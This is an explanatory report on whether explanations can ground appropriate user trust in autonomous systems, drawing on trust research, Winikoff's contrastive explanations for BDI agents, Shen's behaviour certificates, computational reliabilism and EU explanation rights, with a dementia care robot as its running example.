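# Limits of explanation as a basis for user trust in autonomous systems

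## What explanation and trust mean for autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, care robots, and software agents that book trips or clear inboxes for their users. The people who depend on these systems rarely know how they work. Researchers have tried to make machines explain their conclusions since the expert systems of the early 1980s, which were programs that encoded a specialist's rules. Much of the field now called explainable AI rests on the hope that people will trust a machine once it can explain its conclusions.

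Suppose a robot looks after a woman with dementia at home, and it locks the front door when she puts on her coat for an evening walk. The computer scientist Michael Winikoff uses nearly the same case in The Conversation. The robot can let her leave, stop her or inform someone, and her safety conflicts with her freedom and perhaps with her privacy. When she asks why the door is locked, the robot answers that it is dark and she would be alone. Her daughter, who relies on the robot while at work, gets the same explanation on her phone. Both women are users of the robot, in that they rely on it and had no part in building it. It is not obvious that the explanation should make either of them trust the robot more.

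### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system while exposed to harm if it fails. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) treat risk as a precondition for trust, so a person with nothing to lose is not trusting the system. They also hold that people trust an AI system to do something specific, which they call a contract, and say this contract should be explicit. For example, a daughter may trust a robot to keep her mother indoors at night but not to notice a stroke.

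Reliance means acting on a system's output or actions, whatever one believes about the system. The daughter may distrust the robot but rely on it anyway because she cannot afford a carer. The standard source for this distinction is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since operators who doubt the machine and are sure of their own skill tend to keep manual control. An experimenter who counts how often people follow a machine is therefore measuring reliance, and still has to infer trust.

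Trustworthiness is a machine's actual fitness to be depended on for a given task, regardless of how the user feels about it. Calibrated trust is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Lee and See open their review with examples of poor calibration. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Both crews showed overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake when they rejected automatic controllers and put the controllers' benefits at risk.

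Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A robot so charming that the daughter stops checking on her mother would be dangerous, even though it would score well on a trust questionnaire.

Trust can also be at the right level on average but wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the machine can do, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. If the daughter trusts the robot moderately in everything, while it is excellent with pills and hopeless with fires, her trust has poor resolution and low specificity, and its average level doesn't help her decide whether to rely on the robot in a fire.

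Trust can also be at the right level for a bad reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust "warranted" only if the machine's trustworthiness caused it, and allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose the daughter trusts the robot because it has a soft voice, and the robot happens to be good. Her trust is appropriate today, but it would not fall if a software update made the robot worse. This worry is realistic. In studies cited by Lee and See, cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website, and pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

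### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information about a machine that could warrant the daughter's trust. *Performance* is what the machine does and has done, such as how many evenings the robot kept the woman safe and how often it locked the door when her daughter was standing beside her. *Process* is how the machine operates, meaning the rules or calculations that lead from sensor readings to a locked door. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. A robot designed for people recovering from hip surgery but sold to families of dementia patients would fail in terms of purpose, even if it never malfunctioned.

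An answer to "why did you do that?" gives users information about the system's process, but usually only a small part of it. Users infer the rest, guessing at the mechanism from the system's record and at the designer's intentions from the mechanism. Lee and See interpret the research as showing that trust based on several of these kinds of information can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile. Predictability also matters a lot. In experiments they review, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large constant one, and people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

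Lee and See's account poses a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust by explaining. They argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for complete understanding to be practical, so if the daughter could follow everything the robot did, she would have much less need to trust it. *Artificial agents’ explainability to support trust* (Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues, 2022) extends this point to machines that learn, where opaque models generally improve performance but leave people with less understanding of the process. Much of the evidence in Lee and See's 2004 review also comes from pilots and plant operators, who know their equipment in a way the daughter never will.

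### Explanation, transparency, justification and prediction

An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why the system did what it did. For the locked door, the explanation might be that the light sensor gave a reading below a set level and the camera detected only one person in the hall.

Transparency is access to a system's workings, such as its program code and sensor records. Someone who receives the complete code but cannot understand it has transparency without an explanation. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that defines transparency more widely, as an honest transfer of relevant information in a form meaningful to the recipient. Under that standard, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

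A justification gives reasons why the act was right. "People with dementia get lost at night" justifies locking the door, even if the robot locked it because of a loose wire. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) define a justification as an argument for accepting a decision, which need not be connected to how the machine reached it.

P7001 distinguishes explanation from prediction, which is knowing what the machine will do next. One of its levels of transparency for users calls for a robot with a "why did you just do that?" function. Another calls for a "what would you do if … ?" function, so that a user could ask, for example, what the robot would do if she fell. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues judged that both functions went beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it easy to produce fluent answers to either question,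 but those answers may be false.

Of these, prediction is most closely tied to trust, because the user's risk lies in the future. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time. An explanation then shows that the model is right more often about some groups of applicants than others. The model has not improved, but a loan officer can now reasonably trust it on the groups where it is more accurate. The officer benefited from learning where the model tends to be right, though the example is usually read as support for explanation. A table of error rates by group would have worked as well, and they note that well-calibrated probability scores can have the same effect.

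Many why-questions also imply a comparison. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why did you do this instead of that?" The woman probably wants to know why the robot locked the door instead of ringing her daughter to come along, and "It is dark" doesn't explain that choice.

### Faithful and plausible, local and global

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, shows how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In its example, one component makes decisions and another, trained on explanations in ordinary text, writes the reasons for them. In the care robot, a component trained on sentences from human carers might well produce "it is dark and you would be alone" whatever had actually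 triggered the lock. That sentence would be plausible but not necessarily faithful. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim to be plausible. Papagni and colleagues recommend fitting explanations to the user and the setting by making them plausible, arguing that people look for a story that helps them understand the likely causes. They concede that such a story can be false, and propose letting users question the machine's explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was right. The second position looks stronger for the care robot. Questioning may expose an inconsistent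 story, but it won't expose a consistent false one unless the questioner has other evidence, and a woman with dementia would find it hard to question anyone.

A faithful explanation may also cover only part of a system's behaviour. A local explanation covers one decision or a narrow range of cases, while a global explanation covers everything the system does. "It is dark and you would be alone" may be an entirely faithful account of this evening, but the daughter can't learn from it whether the door would open in a fire.

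### Explaining for trust and explaining for confidence

What a user needs to hear also depends on whether she has a choice. Pieters (2010), in *Explanation and Trust*, a study that came out as a journal article in 2011, borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Confidence is assurance without knowledge of the risks or thought of alternatives, the attitude most people have to the electricity supply. Trust, in this narrower sense, is a decision to rely on something after weighing the risks and the alternatives. (Both would count as trust for Lee and See.)

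Explanation for confidence makes the user comfortable without showing how the machine works. Telling the daughter that an independent body has certified the robot is an example. Explanation for trust shows enough of how the machine works and what could go wrong for her to compare it with an alternative, such as a door alarm that rings her phone.

Pieters applies this to electronic voting. Dutch local authorities chose the voting method for their residents, so the government tried to maintain confidence and for a long time insisted that nothing was wrong with the machines. British trials offered voters several methods, so explaining how each one worked could help them choose. Pieters calls the Dutch approach sensible, given that voters had no alternative. That is hard to accept if the aim is calibrated trust. A pressure group had challenged the security of the machines, and since 2009 the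 Dutch have voted only on paper. People who cannot opt out, like the Dutch voters and the woman behind the locked door, arguably have more need to hear about the risks, because they can only complain.

Pieters is more persuasive in arguing that an explanation can have too little detail to show how a system works, or too much for the user to follow. In tests of a Dutch internet voting system, overly complicated procedures for checking one's vote reduced trust in the system. The right amount of detail probably also differs between people. *Social Explainability of AI*, which studies explanations based on outside certification, data security and privacy, found that more technical information predicted higher trust among people with higher digital literacy.

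### Three limits

Doubts about explanation as a basis for trust come down to three separate claims.

- **An accurate explanation may be impossible** to give in a form the user can follow: when a phone's photo album mistakes one cousin for another, the cause is millions of small multiplications that no short, true sentence covers.
- **Explaining may cost more than it gives**: a navigation app that recited its reasons at every junction would make the driver miss some of the turns.
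- **An explanation may be insufficient**: a robot vacuum cleaner can report truthfully that it turned left because its bumper touched a chair, and the owner still has no idea whether it will stop at the top of the stairs.

The vacuum cleaner's report was possible and took almost no effort to produce, so an explanation can be insufficient even where the other two limits do not apply. The care robot is a clearer example. Suppose its door software has one rule: after sunset, lock the door if there is only one person in the hall. An explanation of that rule is short, faithful and global. Anyone who hears it can see that the rule makes no exception for fire, and the daughter who understands it perfectly ought to trust the robot less. Fixing the problem requires changing the rule, which better methods of explanation would not do.

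The other limits can also occur separately. An engineer might be able to reconstruct the whole evening from the robot's records in a week, but that is far too long for a woman who wants a walk. Another robot may have handled ten thousand evenings well even though nobody can summarise how it decides. There is a separate dispute about whether such a record, or any other behaviour certificate (evidence about how a system behaves, such as a test result or a proof), can support trust without an explanation. Winikoff, for example, counts explanation among the prerequisites for trust. In practice the limits interact, since shortening an explanation to save the user's time can easily make it false.

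### Whose trust

This report concerns the user's trust. Other people need explanations of the same robot for other purposes, and an explanation that serves them may be useless to the user. Winfield (2017) remarks in his blog post *the infrastructure of life 2* that an elderly relative does not need to understand her care robot in the way the engineer who repairs it does. Developers need explanations that help them find faults. Rosenfeld and Richardson think the raw reasoning records of early expert systems are more useful for this than for any other purpose, because reading them requires an understanding of the technical detail.

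A court wants to establish what caused a particular harm and who is responsible for it. P7001 therefore sets different requirements for different groups. For users, the lowest level is a manual. For accident investigators, the levels rise from a recording of the scene, through a time-stamped log of sensor inputs and motor outputs, to a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. Lawyers may also want the manufacturer's ethical risk assessment and quality-management certificates. The finished standard, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), was published in March 2022.

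These groups also differ in what they can check. The developer can switch on a lamp, run the software again and see whether the door still locks. A court can obtain the log and call an expert to interpret it, but only after the harm has happened. The daughter has to decide before she leaves for work, and she usually cannot compare the sentence on her phone with what happened inside the robot.

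## The case that users need explanations

In *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2018) argues that nobody can appropriately trust a care robot that cannot explain why it locked the door, even if it always locks the door at the right time. The paper is a research agenda without experiments of its own. Winikoff argues that each of three prerequisites is necessary for trust, but says he cannot claim that all three together are enough.

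### Winikoff's three prerequisites

Winikoff's first requirement for trust is recourse, meaning that anyone the system harms must have some way to get compensation, either by suing the manufacturer or through insurance. New Zealand's national scheme, for example, covers every resident and visitor for personal injury. Without recourse, people could reasonably trust only a system that never fails, and all systems fail sometimes. Winikoff requires explanation as well as recourse.

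Explanation comes second. Winikoff wants users to be able to understand the answer, and suggests that it could take the form of a conversation.

Verification and validation means checking, before anyone uses an autonomous system, that it will have certain key properties in every situation. Winikoff thinks testing cannot establish this, because these systems behave in ways too complex to test thoroughly. He therefore asks for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a written specification. People sometimes trust their lives to unverified systems, and he calls that trust excessive.

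The prerequisites support one another. Someone who wants compensation has to show what caused the harm, so the system must keep adequate records. An explanation drawn from those records can serve as evidence. Recourse covers the failures that happen despite verification, since a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. An engineer could prove that the care robot always follows its sunset rule, and the daughter might still need an explanation of the rule to notice that the engineer did not account for fires.

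Winikoff adds a fourth element, which he considers helpful but not essential. A system could store human values such as safety and autonomy and use them in its decisions. It could then draw on those values to explain its decisions in human terms, and engineers could verify that it takes them into account. In his popular article for The Conversation, he lists human values instead of verification and calls the prerequisites "educated guesses" because nobody had yet run the experiments.

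The paper also excludes tasks where people reject machine autonomy altogether, such as prison sentencing, and hypothetical machines with human-level intelligence. More importantly, it excludes systems that learn and change over time, because checks made at the design stage may no longer hold for them and because they can develop new biases. Self-driving cars, drones, nursing robots, personal software agents and smart homes all remain in scope. It is unclear whether the paper covers a neural network that is trained once and then frozen, since such a network does not change in use but nobody wrote its rules.

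The evidence that users need explanations is weak. Winikoff relies partly on a 1981 survey by Teach and Shortliffe, in which physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of a medical decision-support system and did not demand perfect accuracy. But those physicians could compare the advice with their own training before acting on it. The daughter has no such training, and the robot acts without waiting for her. Winikoff also mentions a meta-analysis of trust in robots, which found that the robot's performance mattered most. His case is more convincing as an argument about what people can do with an explanation.

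### What users can do with an explanation

Prediction is the use of explanations most directly connected to trust. If the daughter learns that the lock depends on sunset and on the number of people in the hall, she can work out that it will also close at half past four on a December afternoon, when her mother likes to feed the birds. Explanations matter most when correct behaviour looks wrong. In The Conversation, Winikoff gives the example of software that assigns tasks to rescuers after a disaster. An assignment may seem odd to one rescuer but be right for the whole operation, and without a reason she cannot tell it from a mistake.

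Explanations can also show the limits of a machine's competence. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, imagines an investigator questioning a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The car first answers that it could not stop because another car was close behind, and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. Further questions reveal that packages obscured the pedestrian's body, so the image-processing component did not classify the pedestrian as human and the system gave priority to avoiding other cars. A passenger who heard this would have good reason to be nervous outside a shopping centre, but no new reason to be nervous on a motorway. Such information improves what Lee and See call the resolution of trust. In this example, however, it came out only after a crash, and Winikoff lists how to identify and communicate the situations in which a system tends to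 fail as an open research question.

A third use of explanations is contesting a decision, which is mainly a matter of accountability. Consumers who cannot see why a decision went against them cannot challenge it, according to BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) likewise says explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. An applicant refused a loan by a scoring program needs to know which entry in his file was wrong, and he can use that knowledge without trusting the program. The link to trust is indirect. People may be more willing to depend on a system if they know they can get its mistakes corrected.

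Finally, an explanation lets people check whether the machine acted for acceptable reasons. Fairness is the main concern, since a lender that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity wrongs them even if they should have been rejected on other grounds. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and drives on a pavement, while taking care not to hit anyone. Afterwards he explains that saving a life mattered more than obeying traffic laws. Most people would accept that reason, but would not excuse the same driving by someone who was late for lunch.

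Langley wants machines to be capable of the same defence, and distinguishes three abilities. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, including informal ones such as not cutting in front of another car. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and also explains its activities in terms of them. He hypothesises that any system with the first two abilities will have the third without additional mechanisms, because designers can encode norms much as they encode goals. He proposes testing this in simulated city driving by adding each ability separately and then combining them.

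Whether a system's reasons are acceptable also affects trust. A passenger who hears that her car ran a red light to get a dying man to hospital learns that it ranks saving a life above obeying traffic law, which helps her predict what it will do in the next emergency. But she learns this only if the car used that ranking when it made the decision.

### How a machine can report its actual reasons

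Langley accepts only genuine accounts of why a system acted, not plausible stories constructed afterwards. He concludes that designers should build agents whose decision-making is transparent from the start. Such an agent has to generate and evaluate alternatives, record what it considered, retrieve the part relevant to a question, and put it into understandable words.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents come close to this design. A BDI agent is a program that explicitly stores its beliefs about the world, its goals (the "desires") and its plans, and acts by choosing plans that suit its current beliefs. Its "intentions" are the plans it has committed to. The design suits explanation because research finds that people explain their own choices by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", meaning preferences for one thing over another.

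In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) extends this approach to questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?", where X is the action the agent took and F, the foil, is one it did not take. His example is an office agent whose goal is to get coffee. Its program is a tree with that goal at the top and three options below it: free coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card; free and better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, which requires her to be there; and good but expensive coffee from a shop, which requires money. For the kitchen option, the agent can use its own card or borrow one.

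One day Ann is out. The agent has money and could borrow a card, but it takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone asks why it took its own card. To answer in full, the software goes through every point in the tree above that action and collects the goals, the conditions that held or failed, and the preferences that decided each choice. This produces six factors.

If the person instead asks why the agent took its own card *rather than a colleague's*, the software drops the goals and conditions that the two actions share. It keeps a goal or condition only if it lies above the action taken (X) in the tree and not above the alternative (F). For choices, it also keeps the lowest point above both actions, because their paths separate there.

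| Factor in the full explanation | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The goal was to get kitchen coffee | No | Borrowing a card would have served the same goal |
| A staff card was available | No | This is a condition of the whole kitchen option |
| Ann was not in her office | No | This concerns the choice of coffee, higher in the tree |
| Kitchen coffee ranked above shop coffee | No | This also concerns the choice of coffee |
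| The agent had its own card | Yes | The action depended on it and borrowing did not |
| Using its own card ranked above borrowing | Yes | This decided between the two cards |

Only two factors remain in the answer: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that card to borrowing one. The software also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about X found nothing surprising before it.

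People often ask "why X?" without naming the foil, the alternative they have in mind. The software then finds every action that could have replaced X and keeps any factor that would matter for at least one of them. In the coffee example, this means including all six factors again, because walking to the shop was another possible first step. The software therefore needs to know which alternative the user had in mind to give the shorter answer.

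These explanations are faithful because the agent's program and the explanation draw on the same tree, together with a record of which conditions held at the time. A designer could instead let a machine decide by some other method and keep a separate set of goals for explaining its decisions, but Winikoff warned in 2018 that the two could differ. Even a faithful explanation can show that the agent ranked its own card above a borrowed one but not why, unless it includes extra information about values.

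### Shorter explanations and their effect on trust

To test how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, and up to five levels and five branches at each choice or sequence. He modelled these settings on an existing tree with 22 nodes. For every action in every tree, he compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive one for each possible foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length as the full one grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics system. This is good evidence that the method can handle larger programs of this kind, although counting factors does not measure whether anyone understands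 them.

The study with people had less encouraging results. Winikoff recruited adults online and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Each participant read about two systems, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group read full explanations of what the systems did, one read contrastive explanations, and one read none. Software selected the factors for the explanations, and someone put them into English by hand.

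Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). But neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which is higher than with full explanations, though not significantly.

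In two of the six scenarios, participants who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done what it should than participants who had read none. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or too complex reduce trust. Some of his examples read oddly. When the robot took ingredients from the cupboard, its full explanation included the statements that it had not collected the ingredients, had not collected everything it needed, and wanted to collect everything it needed.

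Shorter explanations also had problems. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one case, the robot explained that it had flipped a pancake with a spatula because it had a spatula. That answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake in the air, but it leaves out that the first side was ready, which someone wondering about the timing would have wanted to know.

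I would not put much weight on the drone figures, because the drone was delivering supplies in two of its three scenarios, but the full explanation refers to "a task to guide the first responder".

Readers who noticed the mismatch may have trusted the drone less because of it, regardless of how long the explanation was. Each group also had only about 35 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

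The design limits what the study can show about Winikoff's prerequisites. Both systems behaved correctly in every scenario, so he could count more trust as better trust, but he could not test whether explanations help people distrust a bad robot. The participants also had nothing to lose if the pancakes burned, so Jacovi and colleagues would say they were not trusting the robot at all. The results give little support to the claim that explanation is necessary for appropriate trust, though they do not refute it. They also count against the simpler hope that people will trust a machine more because it explains itself.

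### What European law requires

European law requires explanations mainly so that people can challenge decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer's credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. The EU's data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and a second court asked what the company had to do in practice.

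The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, summarises what a company must tell a customer about such an assessment. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

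Complexity therefore does not appear to excuse a company from explaining its algorithm. The more complicated an algorithm is, the less a customer gains from a copy of it, and the ruling makes the company responsible for explaining it in terms the customer can follow. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an appealing explanation that is unrelated to the calculation. The law thus requires an explanation that is both faithful and easy to understand, which presupposes that companies can provide one.

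Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right does not extend to safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A robot locking a private front door does not obviously fall under any of the listed uses.

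The right to explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for the high-risk uses in question to 2 December 2027, but the delay affects only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 itself is in Chapter IX, under remedies, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

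People may still find the right hard to use before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An organisation could therefore argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must still comply by 2 August 2030.

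### What the case assumes about learned systems

The coffee agent can explain itself because a programmer wrote down its goals, conditions and preferences. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody needs to write such a list. Supporters who extend the case for explanation to learned systems have to assume that something inside these systems plays the same role as the coffee agent's beliefs and goals, and that someone can find it and describe it accurately.

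Langley says that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice" for explainable agency, and he would use other methods. His position is consistent, but it means giving up learned decision-making wherever a machine has to account for its actions, even if the learned version performs better.

Winikoff's proposed design for a self-driving car tries to include learned components. Each part of the car has its own explaining program, and a single interface passes the user's questions to the right one. In his imagined crash, the planner can truthfully report that it gave priority to the car behind because it had no belief that a person was ahead. If the user asks why it had no such belief, the question goes to the learned image component, and the answer is that packages hid the pedestrian. A passenger would want to know this, but a real car would need a method that could establish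 it from the network itself. Winikoff suggests highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the classification, and he also asks how anyone could verify that explanations are honest. A tamper-proof recorder would stop people from altering the evidence afterwards, but it would not show that the highlighted pixels were the real reason for the classification.

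## The case for trust without explanation

Winikoff's argument implies that users cannot appropriately trust a learned component if nobody can establish why it classified an image as it did. Several computer scientists and philosophers reject that conclusion. They think a user can have good reason to trust a system that nobody can explain to her, but they disagree about what should replace the explanation. Some would have the daughter ask how the care robot behaved in tests. Others would have her ask who built it, who inspects it and whether those people deserve her trust.

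### Shen's argument from tested behaviour

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the most explicit argument for relying on tests. Shen treats an AI system as a function that turns inputs into outputs. The same input always produces the same output, if the random numbers the program uses count as part of the input. A function has no motives, so the only question is how it will behave.

Shen borrows the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and gives it three parts: a task, defined as a measurable aspect of the system's behaviour; the conditions in which the user will depend on the system; and a test of whether the system succeeds. For the care robot, the task might be to keep the woman from going out alone after dark. The conditions would be evenings in her house, with and without visitors. The robot might pass if she goes out alone on fewer than one evening in a thousand.

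Write f for the system, T for the task, D for the conditions, S for the test of success (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and B for the available evidence. The system's score on the contract is then

P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B )

or, in words, the probability that the system passes, given the evidence. Shen calls this a trustworthiness score. It is an estimate, however, so the daughter and the manufacturer can reasonably arrive at different figures for the same robot if they have seen different evidence.

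The evidence consists of behaviour certificates, each of which pairs an observation with a conclusion about how the system behaves. Some come from running the finished system. If an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels a rotated copy, it will probably mislabel other rotated photographs too. Others come from the system's design. Engineers can build a network so that the order of its inputs cannot affect its output, so nobody needs to test for that.

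Shen would grade certificates from one to five on how well the conclusion follows from the evidence, how much it bears on the contract, and how easily people can understand it. A mathematical proof may score a five on the first criterion but only a one or two on the others. A test on fresh data may score a four on all three. The usual mistake is to conclude too much from the evidence. For example, developers tested early medical models on patients from one hospital and assumed the models would work at another.

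How much of this evidence a person can produce depends on her access to the system, which Shen divides into four levels.

| Level | Access | Example with the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does not know the system exists | A visitor who thinks the front door is jammed |
| 1 | She knows about it but can run it only in limited ways | The daughter, who gets messages on her phone |
| 2 | She can run it at will on any data, without seeing inside | A test laboratory with a copy of the robot |
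| 3 | She can also see how it makes its decisions | An engineer who has a faithful account of its rules |

To judge whether a system will keep a contract, a person needs evidence about its behaviour. Anyone with level 2 access can produce this evidence by running the system on whatever data the contract covers. It follows from these definitions that level 2 access is sufficient for judging the system, though the verdict may be that nobody should use it, and that the understanding that comes only with level 3 is unnecessary. Everyday experience fits this argument. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse for a while and gradually come to trust the device.

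Shen also claims that running a system at will is *necessary* for trust, and that understanding its workings is not sufficient. The support for this is weaker. Software engineers do test long programs as well as reading them, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about code he had "only proved correct, not tried". Regulators do not approve medicines on theory alone. But Shen concedes that knowledge of the workings can be enough when the system and the contract are simple, so the claim holds for many real problems but not as a general rule. The care robot's sunset rule is one exception, because anyone who reads it knows when the software will lock the door without having to run it.

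Shen also appeals to mathematical logic, citing results that nobody can answer some questions about a program without running it. This proves less than it seems to, because running the program may not answer them either. For example, running a program for a year may not show whether it will ever stop.

### Contracts that nobody can sample or write down

Level 2 access is most useful when the tester has plenty of examples from the conditions in which people will use the system. The tester can then measure the failure rate directly, and the only uncertainty comes from the size of the sample. Shen calls this estimation and recommends it wherever possible. (How large the sample has to be is a serious problem of its own for rare accidents.)

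Some conditions cannot be tested directly. For example, nobody will set fire to the woman's house to see whether the robot unlocks the door. Researchers can stage a fire with an actor and a smoke machine, but they then have to infer how the robot would behave in a real one. Shen accepts such inference as the fallback. It is still evidence about behaviour, but it depends on a judgement that the staged condition resembles the real one in the ways that matter, and someone who knows what the robot's software responds to can judge this better.

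Other contracts are hard to write down. The daughter wants the robot to keep her mother safe while respecting her freedom, and no one has a formula for balancing the two. Shen acknowledges that such difficulties lead some researchers to prefer explanations, but argues that people should define what they want in measurable terms. Fairness suggests how hard this is, since researchers have defined it in dozens of ways, some of which contradict one another. Whoever picks the definition also settles a moral question, and a woman with dementia is unlikely to have much say in it.

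A contract can also be precise but wrong. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This was true of the records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but it would be dangerous to use the prediction to decide who needs intensive care. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the prediction. Someone with level 2 access could have exposed the problem by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, but would have had to think of asthma first. The researchers chose a less accurate model because they could read it and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

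Shen grants that looking inside a system can yield useful certificates from little or no data, that it can help when people have only a vague idea of what they want, and that it is especially good at revealing faults. One classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the picture. Anyone who learns this can predict, without collecting more photographs, that it will do badly on sauce in a jar. But dozens of reassuring facts about a system's reasoning would not establish that it works. The argument therefore succeeds as a claim about what testers could find out in principle, though in practice they have to know what to look for, and an explanation is one of the better ways to learn that.

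### Medicines, reliability and change over time

Medicine offers a precedent for trusting things that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for about seventy years before anyone knew how it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Some treatments with a good explanation, on the other hand, turned out to be harmful or useless. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them developed the disease and died than in the comparison group. When a theory and a careful trial disagree about whether a treatment works, doctors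 have good reason to believe the trial.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) propose a theory of when doctors may believe an opaque program. They call it computational reliabilism, after the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On their account, if a program for calculating chemotherapy doses gets them right most of the time, and not by luck, medical staff are justified in believing its next answer, even though no human could follow the calculation.

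People can judge whether the program is reliable by using four indicators, all of which come from outside the algorithm. They can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, which engineers call verification and validation. They can check whether a result depends on an arbitrary feature of the model (robustness analysis). They can look at how earlier systems of this kind succeeded or failed, and they can ask experts.

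Durán and Jongsma also argue against trying to look inside an opaque program. Suppose a hospital uses a second program to explain the first, say by colouring the parts of a mole that led to a diagnosis of melanoma. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the colours represent what the first program did. If the second program is opaque too, she has the same problem with it. This is a good objection to relying on an explanation merely because it looks convincing. But by Durán and Jongsma's own standard, an explaining program with a long record of accuracy would be as believable as any other reliable program. The objection also doesn't apply to systems like Winikoff's coffee agent, whose explanations come from the same tree that determines their actions.

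They do not think that a justified belief settles what to do. A program may correctly report that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to keep the baby safe, while others would wait for symptoms for the same reason, because antibiotics have side effects. A care robot acting by itself has no doctor to weigh such things, so even if it could reliably detect evening walks, that would not justify locking the door.

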